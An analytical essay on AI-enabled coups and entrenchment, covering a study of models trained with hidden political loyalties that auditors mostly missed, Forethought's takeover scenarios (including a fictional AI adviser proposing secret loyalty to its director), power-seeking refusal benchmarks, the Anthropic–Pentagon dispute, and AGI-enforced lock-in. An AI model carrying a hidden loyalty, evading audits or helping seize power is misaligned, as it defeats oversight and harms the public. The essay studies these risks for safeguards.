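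The researchers then tested whether an outside auditor could find the loyalty by prompting the model and reading its replies. Five such techniques, each tried 30 times per model, never succeeded when the auditor didn't know which politician the model favoured, even if the auditor knew what kind of conversation triggered the behaviour. When the auditor knew the politician's name, the best technique succeeded in 17% of attempts. An automated auditing system also couldn't reliably tell the altered models from normal ones without the name.

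Checking the training data worked better. A second AI model rated random samples of the data for how worrying they looked. When one-eighth of the data came from the tampering, five of the seven worst-rated samples were tampered data. When the share was about 3%, one of the three worst-rated samples was. These numbers are tiny, but a single suspicious sample could be enough to start an investigation.

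The experiment supports giving auditors access to training data, and suggests that they should not certify a model just by talking to it. It is weaker evidence about coups, because the models had learned a habit of responding in certain situations, whereas a coup would require a system that could judge when to act and pass its loyalty to its successors. Even the simple habit appeared less reliably in the automated audits than in the main test. The study also didn't examine the models' internal workings, which earlier researchers have used to find hidden objectives. But an attacker with better techniques might disguise the training data, and an executive might control who sees it.

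Davidson thinks an executive would find it very hard to get away with giving an AI model a secret loyalty today. Employees might run their own tests, and records of the training might survive. Even five years later, someone could expose the plot by running a new test on a stored copy of the model.

### Exclusive access

A small group could also gain an advantage by having much better AI than everyone else. Forethought calculates that by 2030 an AI company might be able to run between one and ten billion copies of a human-level system, each working about five times as many hours as a person. This assumes that the systems use computing power as efficiently as the human brain, which is not yet certain. Even a far smaller AI workforce could give its owner more strategists, lawyers and hackers than any government employs.

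Access to the most advanced AI could narrow to a few people. Rising costs, faster progress at the leading company or a government merger could reduce the number of advanced AI projects. Inside each project, security rules could restrict who uses the best systems, and automation could replace the researchers who now need access. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them. If a year's worth of progress took five weeks, as in Chan and colleagues' projection, a three-month delay would put the public behind by about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

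Davidson expects AI to become good at persuasion before political strategy, because training data contains many arguments and people's reactions to them. Political strategy is harder to train because the results of a plan in a complicated society take years to appear and have many causes. Exclusive access to an AI that programs brilliantly would help a plotter hack or tamper with models, but might not help much in managing a parliament.

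### Three routes to power

A plotter could subvert an existing military in three ways. If the military's robots obeyed one commander, that commander could order them to seize power. If the robots were secretly loyal to someone outside the chain of command, that person could give the order. A plotter with far better hacking tools could also disable some systems and take over others, which would be easier if the same AI project had designed most of them, because they might share the same flaws. All three methods require the military to have deployed autonomous weapons widely, but it need not have replaced every soldier.

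A small group could also build a new force. Private armies are normally hard to hide because they need many workers and a lot of time. In one of Forethought's scenarios, a company replaces its staff with AI, builds a huge network of factories and robots, and then converts the network to make small armed drones when the government tries to break the company up. This route bypasses military procurement but requires something like an industrial explosion, for which there is much less evidence than for faster AI research.

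The remaining route is an executive coup, in which an elected head of state gradually removes the limits on their power, as happened in Venezuela. Governments often lack the staff to use their legal powers fully, and cheap AI labour would let a president investigate every opponent's taxes and permits. Obedient AI systems could replace officials who might refuse or leak an order, including those who run elections. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would also depend less on its citizens' taxes, much as some oil-rich governments do now.

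The executive route is probably the most likely to succeed, because it builds on something that already happens without AI. It also requires the least new technology, and it doesn't need secret loyalties because the president can claim that each step is legitimate.

### One scenario, step by step

Forethought also tells a story about a fictional American scientist, Dr Nathan Reeves, in which singular loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access work together. The table lists what each step requires.

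| What happens | What has to be true |
|---|---|
| In 2030 the US government merges advanced AI development into one project and appoints Reeves to lead it | Companies and Congress accept the merger, and one person receives very broad authority |
| Reeves replaces the human researchers with AI that answers only to him | AI can do all the research, and nobody insists on keeping human staff |
| Fearing that the Pentagon will misuse the technology, he asks his AI adviser for help, and it suggests making all future systems secretly loyal to him | The adviser has no effective rule against this, and nobody else reads its logs |
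| Each generation passes the loyalty to the next, and outside testers find nothing | The loyalty survives repeated redesign, and no outsider has comparable AI |
| The military deploys drones, tanks and communication networks that are loyal to Reeves | Specialised weapons inherit the loyalty, and no independent supplier provides a check |
| When the president tries to escalate a foreign conflict, robots surround the White House | The systems obey Reeves, not their own goals, and nobody can switch them off |
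| Reeves declares himself head of state | Human troops don't resist effectively, and the country either complies or can't stop him |

If each row had an 80% chance of coming true given the rows before it, the whole story would have a 21% chance. The true figures could be much lower, and some rows contain several assumptions. But the general danger is more likely than any one detailed story about it, because it could come about in other ways. For example, a president could demand obedience openly instead of relying on the secret loyalty.

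It looks especially doubtful that an AI company could extend its control from the laboratory to weapons. Davidson points out that a general AI model wouldn't directly control every drone, so it would have to help design hundreds of specialised systems that all stayed under the plotter's control, while contractors and military reviewers looked for flaws. Militaries already worry about foreign spies tampering with their equipment, and he accepts that this part of a company coup may be impossible.

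### Who could stop it

Competing AI projects could check each other. Davidson thinks even two would provide much of the benefit, since each could audit the other's models for secret loyalties. One company's system might control a military robot while another's could shut the robot down. A company would also find it much harder to stage a coup if its competitor supplied half the army.

Competition among AI companies does more to prevent coups by the companies themselves than coups by a head of state. A head of state's opponents can't install their own AI on robots that the government owns. They could use AI to write a strong legal challenge, but the AI inside government ministries would still follow the head of state's instructions.

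A plotter might also fear losing power to the AI. Filan suggested that a company able to train a model to hide its loyalty from everyone else should worry that the model was hiding different goals from the company. Even a 5% chance of this might deter an executive who already has a comfortable life. Davidson replied that the company could have much better tests than outside auditors. A model that could fool the auditors' less sophisticated tests without having seen them might still fail a highly sophisticated test that nobody had taught it to pass. He expects secret loyalties to become possible before AI can deceive its own developers that well, since many AI researchers could work together on installing a loyalty.

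Davidson conceded part of Filan's point. Someone planning a coup would want to spread the AI through the army quickly, and a company that feared its own AI would hesitate to do so. But this protects the government only if the plotter is cautious. Forethought argues that if the plotter wrongly trusts the AI, the coup could still succeed before the AI seized power for itself.

Courts, legislatures and loyal officials have the best chance of stopping a president who acts in public. They can refuse funding, rule against a deployment, or require military robots to obey more than one person. Davidson's example of Venezuela shows that the struggle can go back and forth, since the country's eventual autocrat spent time in prison before winning power. But in one of Forethought's examples, judges under pressure allow a president to replace officials with loyal AI. A later ruling against him would be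 harder to enforce, because the people who might have refused his orders would be gone. These institutions can therefore check a president, but mostly if they act before automation is complete.

On the AXRP podcast, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%, but called the number "very made up". He thinks it likely that a few companies will develop superintelligent AI, that their leaders will face few effective checks, and that some of those leaders will want more power. He is less sure that anyone would take an extreme step such as installing a secret loyalty, or that the plan would work. As an illustration, he gave two uncertain steps a 40% chance each, or 16% for both. He wondered whether his estimate should be higher, because either a company or a president could stage the coup. Two independent routes with a 16% chance each would give about 29%. He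 set no deadline, so the estimate mainly shows that he considers the danger serious. He gave a similar figure for a takeover by AI itself. He thinks countries that are already autocratic, such as China and Russia, are at much greater risk of a coup.

### Safeguards

Forethought proposes measures meant to prevent any one person from controlling the models, the weapons or the information about them. It recommends that independent auditors check a model's internal workings, training data and code for secret loyalties. Companies would also divide development among several teams and require more than one person to review each change. They would store a digital fingerprint of each finished model in several places so that people could detect later tampering. These measures would have to apply to senior executives too, because they are the most likely culprits.

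The report recommends that the military buy AI from several independent projects. Using several weapons manufacturers would not be enough if they all designed their products with the same AI. Different officers could command different robots, or several people could have to approve any action by a large group of robots. The report also suggests an off-switch that doesn't depend on the AI's judgement. This may be the most dependable proposal because it could still work if the audits had missed something, provided the plotter didn't control the switch.

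Sharing access to AI would reduce a small group's advantage. The report recommends making strategic advice widely available, while giving hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. Weapons research would stay restricted, but more than one branch of government would oversee it. Auditors and a broad group of employees would have access to the best AI research systems, since otherwise a company might give its AI loyalties that nobody else could detect.

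Rules for the AI itself are harder to write, because a rule against inserting secret loyalties might also stop legitimate safety research, such as Lamerton and Roger's experiments. The report suggests allowing such research but either recording and reviewing it or requiring several people to approve it.

Requiring AI to obey the law also has problems, because people disagree about the law most sharply during a constitutional crisis. If AI always deferred to a court or committee, that body could use it to stage a coup. Filan also pointed out that the United States began with an illegal break from Britain, and that AI that enforced every law might prevent justified rebellions. Davidson agreed that this was a real drawback. He suggested that AI might predict what judges acting in good faith would decide. The AI would then not have to obey a corrupt court, but it would have to decide what good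 faith means.

All of these safeguards cost money or slow down work, and a powerful leader could try to remove them. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar reply that safeguards could still stop the many people who would accept an easy opportunity to seize power but would not spend years creating one, even if a determined plotter would find a way round. Their argument is plausible, but they have no data on how many potential plotters are opportunists of this kind.

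### One AI project or several

Some Americans, including members of a congressional commission, have called for a national AI effort modelled on the Manhattan Project. A single project could better protect its models from foreign theft. It might also spend more on safety, because it would have no domestic competitor to race against.

Forethought argues that concentrating AI development in a single project would make a coup easier. No outside group would know as much about hidden loyalties in AI systems, so the project would in effect audit itself, perhaps with AI that was already compromised. With no competitors, it would have less reason to share its best systems. The government and armed forces would also depend on one supplier, so a single flaw or secret loyalty could affect all their AI.

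The report therefore recommends avoiding a merger unless it is necessary to reduce other risks. But Davidson said on AXRP that a carefully designed central project could be safer than today's arrangements, because little now constrains the companies or stops a president from demanding unrestricted AI. He would still prefer several companies under strong regulation.

Much depends on who would run a central project. Courts, legislators from several parties and allied governments might oversee it, or one official might receive Reeves's authority in the name of speed. A government that merged its companies because it feared an enemy would be under pressure to choose the single official. Keeping several projects gives spies more targets, but merging companies later is easier than recreating independent competitors. The case for several projects therefore seems stronger, unless theft of the models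 becomes an immediate danger.

### What developers' rules say and what models do

In April 2025 Forethought observed that existing rules for AI behaviour did not aim to prevent coups. Developers' published rules have since come closer to that aim. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) reports that Anthropic now states that its models should not help concentrate power illegitimately, and that OpenAI states that its models should not help erode civic participation. Anthropic's rule, which is in the constitution it published for its Claude models in January 2026, addresses illegitimate power more directly, but a model still has to recognise when a request is illegitimate.

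*PowerBench* tests how often AI models refuse to help people gain power over others. The researchers wrote 576 requests in which the user wanted to gain power, reduce someone else's, or take power from another party, and sent them to 12 American and 12 Chinese models. Another AI model judged whether each reply gave meaningful help. On average, the models refused 3.1% of requests to gain power at nobody's expense and 23.6% of requests to take it from someone. When the request was to take power, they refused 13.8% of the time if the target was an individual and 41.3% if it was a whole society.

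The models were usually more cautious when more people would lose power, but they still helped with more than half of the requests involving the largest power grabs. Average refusal rates for all power-related requests ranged from 1% to about 35% across models, so someone refused by one model could try another.

These results don't show that models would help with an open coup. The requests named no method and involved no illegal acts, and each conversation was a single message. Martorell and colleagues also switched off the models' step-by-step reasoning, although a preliminary test of eight models suggested that reasoning makes refusals less common. The study is more relevant to executive coups, in which many steps look lawful. A model that assesses each request separately might help with all of them, which is why Forethought recommends reviewing patterns of use over time.

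When the user claimed to be an AI agent, the odds that a model would refuse to help with a power grab roughly doubled. This could slow a plotter who used AI systems to direct other AI systems, but an agent could avoid the extra refusals by pretending to be human.

The organisation that deploys a model can also change how it behaves. *AuAu* (Einwiller, Klabunde and Lemmerich, 2026) tested 17 models for authoritarian attitudes, and a simple standing instruction made 15 of them promote authoritarianism more strongly. *InfoOps Bench* (Quelle, Bright and Neudert, 2026) found that most of a different set of 17 models would assist authoritarian states' foreign influence campaigns at least some of the time. Writing propaganda is very different from seizing a government, but a ruler who put AI into every ministry would write its standing instructions.

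The rules a company publishes for its AI model may not cover every version of it. AI companies give some employees access to versions with few safety restrictions, and a government may ask for different terms from the public's. The Pentagon did so in its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude.

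## The dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude, Anthropic's AI model, since 2024. Anthropic let the military use it to analyse foreign intelligence and carry out cyberattacks, but its terms always prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which a weapon selects and attacks targets without a person's decision. In early 2026 the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, demanded that Anthropic drop both limits. When the company refused, the government tried to cut it off from federal work. Two courts then disagreed about whether this was legal, and neither had to settle who should decide what a state's AI will refuse to do.

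### How the dispute unfolded

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, sets out the facts, most of which are undisputed. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million. That autumn it told the company to remove every restriction on Claude and accept "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two on surveillance and weapons. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, and Under Secretary of War Emil Michael emailed each other about the contract from December until early March.

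On 24 February Amodei met the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth. Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns understandable, but said that other suppliers had never raised them and would never hold a veto over the department. He gave the company until 5 p.m. on 27 February to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, which would shut it out of military work. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without the limits. He was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential to it.

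Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology, giving some six months to phase it out. About an hour later Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could do any business with Anthropic. He signed the formal designation on 3 March, under two statutes. The following morning Michael sent Amodei new contract language and wrote that they were "very close here".

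Anthropic challenged one designation before Lin in California and the other in the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington. Lin blocked the first on 26 March. She noted that the government had never before applied that label to an American company (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026). The D.C. Circuit refused to suspend the second while it considered the case. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* reports that the judges thought a financial risk to one company mattered less than keeping courts out of military purchasing during an active conflict. Lin issued her full ruling in Anthropic's favour on 27 August, and the D.C. Circuit ruled against the company on 25 September.

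### Why the courts disagreed

Lin was applying 10 U.S.C. 3252, which Lawfare traces to a foreign intelligence service's use of a USB drive to get malware into classified military networks. The statute defines a supply chain risk as the risk that "an adversary" may sabotage or otherwise subvert a national security system. Lin held that the statute covers covert, hostile acts, and that a company's open argument about its contract is not such an act.

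The D.C. Circuit applied 41 U.S.C. 4713, part of a 2018 law on federal supply chains. The statute covers the risk that "any person" might sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" it. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. As the National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* explains, they held that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks, and that the company's reasons don't matter. Katsas accepted that Anthropic had "noble intentions", according to RedState's *DC Circuit Backs Pentagon in AI Showdown With Anthropic* (2026).

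| | Lin, 27 August | D.C. Circuit, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Statute | 10 U.S.C. 3252 | 41 U.S.C. 4713 |
| Who must pose the risk | An adversary | Any person |
| Is bad intent necessary? | Yes | No |
| Why the government acted | To punish public criticism | Anthropic refused a contract term |
| Was the procedure fair? | No, Anthropic should have had a hearing first | Yes, it had prompt notice and could contest the decision |
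| Result | Blocked the designation and the wider federal ban | Upheld exclusion from the Pentagon's supply chain |

The statutes explain why the courts reached different conclusions on supply chain risk, but not why they disagreed about the Constitution. Lin found that the government had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. Nobody at the Pentagon had mentioned a supply chain risk until the dispute reached the press, and Michael complained of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press" in his memorandum justifying the designation. The D.C. Circuit found instead that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a term that the department considered essential.

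Part of the explanation may be that the courts were judging different measures. Lin also ruled on the president's order to every agency and on Hegseth's ban on contractors' unrelated dealings with Anthropic, which the government conceded had no basis in statute. Those measures are much easier to read as punishment than a decision to keep Claude out of the Pentagon's own systems is.

The courts also looked at different evidence of danger. Michael had written that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation. Anthropic showed that it could not, because a deployed model doesn't change, the company can neither see the military's prompts nor switch the model off, and the Pentagon tests each new version before using it. The government then abandoned the claim, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), and the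 D.C. Circuit relied instead on Anthropic's control over training. Katsas wrote that a defence system supported by Claude might "fail to engage" when needed, according to MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*.

Two incidents supported this worry, but both look like weak evidence. Claude had refused some requests at the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, but the agency was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic worked with the government to fix the problem. An Anthropic executive had questioned Claude's use in an overseas military operation, which press reports identified as the capture of the Venezuelan leader Nicolás Maduro, but Amodei later told the Pentagon that the company had no objection.

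The broader worry is more serious, because nobody can fully predict what a language model will refuse. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that Rao called Claude "a fundamental black box" at the hearing in May. But the government conceded before Lin that Claude was no riskier in this respect than other companies' models, so switching to one of them would not remove the problem.

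The third judge on the panel, Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissented. She thought Congress had aimed the 2018 law at threats such as foreign sabotage. She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk being labelled a national security threat.

Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit on 13 October to rehear the case. Seventeen former national security officials supported the request, pointing out that Hegseth had announced the designation four days before making the formal finding. The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*), and the court had not decided by 20 November. Morse expects the full court to grant the request because it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018 (Morse, 2026, *The D.C. Circuit Curbed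 Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

Meanwhile, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its own systems and from the work contractors do for it. Lin's injunction still blocks the broader measures, as Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* explains.

### Who should set the limits

The Pentagon's best argument is that voters can remove a president but not a supplier's chief executive. The D.C. Circuit similarly held that the president and the Secretary of War must balance the risks of new technology. If suppliers could rule out lawful missions, defence policy would depend partly on which companies happened to make the best AI. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, who filed a brief supporting the government, argues in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (2026) that the military can't plan around an essential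 system if its supplier keeps control over lawful uses. Michael said Anthropic had suggested that officials could call the company to ask for an exception, which would be hopeless in a fast-moving battle.

This is a strong argument for buying a different model but a much weaker one for punishing Anthropic, which had repeatedly offered to help the Pentagon switch suppliers. Lin agreed that the department could choose whichever supplier it liked.

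Anthropic defended its two limits on different grounds. It said Claude was not yet reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare, an objection that would weaken as models improved. On surveillance, it argued that existing law was not written for what AI makes possible. American agencies have bought location records from data brokers, though they would need a warrant to demand such records from a phone company. If language models took over the analysts' work, as in the estimate for China, the government could learn far more about its citizens without any change in the law.

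A gap in the law doesn't mean that a company should fill it, though. Executives can change their minds or leave, and Anthropic itself gave up most of its other restrictions during the negotiations. A company planning a coup could also use the power to decide what military AI refuses to do.

The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, supported Anthropic in court but thinks Congress should decide. Its analyst Matthew Guariglia argues in Homeland Security News Wire's *Judge Rules DOD Unlawfully Retaliated Against Anthropic* that people's privacy shouldn't depend on closed-door negotiations between the military and an AI company. A statute would bind every supplier and every agency, and voters could hold legislators responsible for it. For surveillance, the EFF's position seems the best of the three. Its weakness is that Congress has not acted, and until it does, contracts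 and the companies' own policies provide only some of the protection a statute would.

Contract limits also protect little if competitors accept the work. On 9 January Hegseth had ordered officials to put an "any lawful use" clause in every Pentagon contract for AI services. OpenAI announced its own Pentagon deal within hours of the break with Anthropic. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, said that the agreement prohibited domestic mass surveillance and required human responsibility for the use of force, and that the Pentagon already reflected both principles in law and policy. Amodei told his staff that the deal's safeguards were "safety theater", though he was describing a rival. OpenAI's limits add little to a promise to obey the law unless they would survive a change in the law or policy behind them.

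Some employees of Anthropic's rivals OpenAI and Google, acting in a personal capacity, filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the D.C. Circuit. This was a mild use of the leverage that employees have while AI companies still need them.

### What the law allows autonomous weapons to do

A contract for all lawful uses can cover fully autonomous weapons, because American rules don't ban them. The main rule is the Pentagon's Directive 3000.09, whose 2023 version defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. The weapons must be designed to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". Senior officials must approve most such weapons before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive these reviews in cases of urgent military need.

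"Appropriate" judgement could mean that a commander approves each target, or only chooses the area and hours in which a weapon may search for targets by itself. The directive is also department policy, so the Pentagon can change it without asking Congress. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses therefore accepts in advance any later loosening of the rules.

The laws of war also require armies to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid excessive civilian harm, whatever weapon they use. Since 2014, countries have discussed rules for autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a United Nations treaty. Negotiators have worked on a draft that would ban those that can't comply with the laws of war and regulate the rest. But the talks proceed by consensus, so one military power can block an agreement.

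In December 2024 the UN General Assembly voted 166 to 3, with 15 abstentions, for further consultations on the subject, but the vote was not binding. The expert group began 2026, the last year of its mandate, with a draft text but no agreement to make it a treaty. It was due to report to the convention's review conference that November.

### Unlawful orders

Whatever the rules are, somebody has to refuse an official's orders when they break those rules. American soldiers must obey lawful orders, but an order is no defence in court if a person of ordinary sense would have known it was unlawful. A few soldiers have gone further than refusing. During the My Lai massacre in 1968, the helicopter pilot Hugh Thompson landed between American troops and Vietnamese villagers and told his crew to fire on the troops if they attacked.

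Most soldiers at My Lai did not behave like Thompson, so human conscience is an unreliable safeguard. But it is spread across many people, and an officer who gives a criminal order can't know which of them will refuse, report it or warn the victims. If thousands of machines run the same model, they will probably all refuse or all obey, and the people who trained the model will have decided which.

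A clause allowing only lawful uses doesn't solve this problem. It makes an illegal use a breach of contract, but it doesn't make the model refuse. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do, so it might never learn of the breach. The model or the people around it would have to prevent the illegal use.

In *Law-Following AI* (2025), the legal scholars Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter argue that AI agents should be built to serve the people they work for only within the law, and to refuse to commit crimes for them. The requirement would cover core parts of constitutional and criminal law, and would matter most in government. Language models can already read statutes, so the statutes would not have to be translated into computer code, as earlier scholars imagined. The law would also place duties directly on AI agents, without necessarily giving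 them rights.

This proposal answers much of the Pentagon's complaint. A law-following model would carry out lawful missions its developer disapproved of and refuse illegal ones even if the president ordered them. Neither Amodei nor Hegseth could add his own exceptions, but someone would still have to decide what the law is.

The government's own lawyers could tell a law-following AI which orders are legal, but they work for the people giving the orders. In 2002 Justice Department lawyers approved interrogation methods that included waterboarding, in opinions that the department later withdrew. Courts are more independent, but they disagree with each other. The D.C. Circuit eventually upheld an exclusion of Claude from the Pentagon's networks, while Lin found that the same campaign against Anthropic violated the Constitution. Davidson has suggested that an AI could predict what good-faith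 judges would decide, but an AI ordered on 3 March to remove Claude from those networks would have had good reasons for either answer.

It would also have needed the answer immediately. Lin took 17 days to issue her first order and more than five months to reach a full ruling, whereas a missile defence system may have seconds. Armed forces already partly solve this by having lawyers review targets and rules of engagement beforehand. AI could work within those limits, refuse clearly criminal orders, and refer doubtful ones to a person when there was time. This would stop an order to fire on a peaceful crowd, but it would be less useful against an executive coup, where each step is arguably legal.

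The D.C. Circuit's ruling creates another obstacle. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation whatever the supplier's motive, training it to refuse illegal orders might count too. The Secretary would still have to find a risk to national security, but Katsas and Rao gave him wide latitude to do so. In MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*, the former officials argue that no company can keep a promise to develop its products safely if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes could lead to a designation. Congress could remove the doubt by requiring law-following AI in government contracts.

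The proposal protects people from rulers who break the law, but gives them little protection when those rulers can write the law themselves. Even an AI that obeyed the law perfectly would not address Anthropic's worry about surveillance, because the company's complaint was that the law allows too much. Legislatures can also grant emergency powers or legalise what they used to forbid. In China, a law-following AI would help internet companies carry out the censorship the law requires.

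## Whether AI could make a regime permanent

An AI system that always enforced the law would protect bad laws as well as good ones. People who live under a bad regime can now expect it to end some day. In *AGI and lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2022) argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual work as well as a person, could change this. They think it would make it possible to preserve a detailed set of values perfectly, and to build institutions that would probably pursue those values for millions of years, and plausibly trillions. This extreme form of entrenchment, in which a regime or a set of values lasts for a very long time and people can hardly change it, is called lock-in.

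### How regimes end

Few autocracies have come close to permanence. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, recorded 280 autocratic regimes between 1946 and 2010. They count a regime as the same one as long as the same kind of group picks the leaders by the same basic rules, so one regime can have several leaders. Rulers lasted about seven years on average before someone ousted them, and regimes lasted about twice as long. About 13% of military regimes collapsed each year, compared with about 2% of monarchies.

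A regime with a 2% risk of collapse each year has an even chance of lasting 34 years and a 13% chance of lasting a century. To have an even chance of lasting a thousand years, it would need a yearly risk of about 0.07%, roughly a thirtieth of the monarchies' rate. AI would therefore have to remove nearly every cause of collapse, including the rare ones.

A dictator's death in office seldom brings down the regime. Erica Frantz and Andrea Kendall-Taylor studied all 79 dictators who died in office between 1946 and 2012. The regime was still in place a year later in 87% of cases, compared with 43% when the leader left in any other way, according to ScienceBlog's *When dictators die, stability reigns*. Keeping a ruler alive for ever would therefore remove only a small risk to the regime.

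Replacing a dictator's successors with copies of him would make more difference to the regime's values than to its hold on power. The Communist Party kept control of the Soviet Union after Stalin died in 1953, but his successor denounced him within three years. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill imagines a Stalin who uploads his mind, or trains an AI to imitate him, and fills the Politburo, the police and the army with copies. No successor with different views would then take over. The copies might struggle to work together, though, since each would share Stalin's suspicion of rivals.

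Defection by insiders is a much more common cause of collapse. Djuve, Knutsen and Wig (2018) examined more than 1,900 regimes in *Patterns of Regime Breakdown since the French Revolution* and found that they most often ended in a coup or were transformed by the people in power. If AI reliably obeyed the ruler and replaced the officers and officials who might defect, it could largely prevent coups by subordinates.

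An AI that obeys a regime's rulers would not stop them from changing the regime themselves, for example by turning a monarchy into a republic or allowing free elections. To prevent that, a ruler would have to build an AI that could overrule him and all his successors. Someone who has just gained absolute power may not want to hand it to a machine, even one that shares his current opinions.

Revolt would become much less dangerous to rulers. Facial recognition in China dampened protests but did not end unrest. Robot soldiers and police could have a larger effect, because unarmed uprisings usually need some soldiers or police to stop obeying orders if they are to succeed, and robots might never do so.

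Whether AI would protect a regime from economic failure is harder to assess. Djuve and colleagues found that regimes were more likely to fall in poor countries and in those with slow-growing or shrinking economies. A crisis can leave a government unable to pay its supporters, but an automated army needs no wages, only electricity and spare parts. AI could also make a country much richer. A ruler could still ignore good advice and wreck the economy, though he might survive mistakes that would have ended earlier regimes.

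AI does less to protect a regime from foreign defeat than from other threats, because the regime's enemies would have AI too. To be safe from foreign defeat, the regime would need to dominate its rivals, reach a binding agreement with them, or have defences they could not overcome.

Gradual change in values could still end a regime. Officials retire, children disagree with their parents, and after a few generations the people running an institution may no longer believe in its original purpose. Digital storage is meant to prevent this.

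### Preserving a constitution

MacAskill summarises a proposal by Finnveden and colleagues in which a government writes a constitution, which can be very complicated, and trains an AGI to understand and enforce it. The AGI either runs the country or settles disputes for police and military AI systems that must obey the constitution. Those systems also watch for anyone building disloyal machines.

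The government stores copies of the AGI's weights, the numbers that determine how it behaves, in several places. Systems that keep learning may drift from their original goals, so the government regularly restores the original AGI and has it check those systems. MacAskill compares this to asking the ghosts of James Madison and Alexander Hamilton what the US Constitution means, instead of having the Supreme Court interpret it.

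Keeping several copies of information can protect it well. Suppose a system keeps three copies, each with a 1% chance of becoming corrupted in any year, independently of the others. Once a year, the system compares the copies, accepts the version that most of them share, and repairs the rest. Even if all corrupted copies contain the same error, the system accepts that error only if at least two copies become corrupted in the same year. The chance of this is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%.

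| Copies | Chance that the error wins in one year | Within 1,000 years | Within a million years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | Almost certain | Almost certain |
| 3 | 1 in 3,400 | 26% | Almost certain |
| 5 | 1 in 100,000 | 1% | Almost certain |
| 7 | 1 in 2.9 million | 0.03% | 29% |
| 9 | 1 in 82 million | 0.001% | 1.2% |

Each extra pair of copies of the stored files reduces the yearly risk from decay about thirtyfold, so decay is unlikely to limit how long a regime lasts.

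The result depends on the copies failing independently. A flaw in shared software or an official with access to every site could corrupt all of them. If such a failure happened once in 10,000 years on average, the risk over a thousand years would be about 10%, however many copies there were. Over a million years, failure would be almost certain.

Voting also can't correct a mistake in the original. If the first AGI had a secret loyalty or slightly misunderstood its instructions, the system would preserve that flaw. Lamerton and Roger's experiment suggests that outsiders could easily miss a secret loyalty before the copying began.

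Interpretation is harder to protect than storage. An AGI restored after 300 years would know nothing about the intervening period, so someone would have to brief it before it could judge anything, and whoever wrote the briefing could mislead it. Asking several copies wouldn't help much, because identical systems given the same briefing would probably make the same mistake. AGIs with different designs would make more independent mistakes, but they might also disagree from the start about what the constitution meant.

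### From possible to likely

*AGI and lock-in* argues that such an institution would be technically feasible. It doesn't show that anyone would choose to build one, or that they would succeed. The argument also depends on two demanding conditions. The AI systems would have to stay aligned while they learned, replaced their own parts and faced unfamiliar situations, and no rival could be strong enough to destroy the institution or force it to change.

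MacAskill argues that events in our lifetimes are fairly likely to have extremely persistent effects. He thinks AGI will probably arrive this century and that an intelligence explosion would probably concentrate power in one country or alliance. Those in charge would have new reasons to hold on to power, such as the prospect of living indefinitely, and AI advisers could tell them how to keep it.

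Data on autocracies support his view of rulers' motives. Geddes and colleagues found that 69% of personalist dictators, who rule without a strong party or army to constrain them, went into exile, went to prison or died violently after losing office, compared with 37% of leaders of dominant-party regimes. Those odds give a ruler reason to want permanent power even without an ideology.

MacAskill also points to rulers who tried to wipe out competing beliefs, but many of them failed. Mary I burned Protestants in England in the 1550s, but her half-sister Elizabeth restored Protestantism soon after succeeding her. Pol Pot was still purging Cambodia's Communist party in 1978, and a Vietnamese invasion removed him from power in January 1979. These cases show that rulers often attempt lock-in, but they give little reason to expect it to succeed without new technology.

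Rulers might not need the complete technology at the start. MacAskill suggests that a government confident of holding power for 10 years could use that time to secure the next 20, and then the next 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity".

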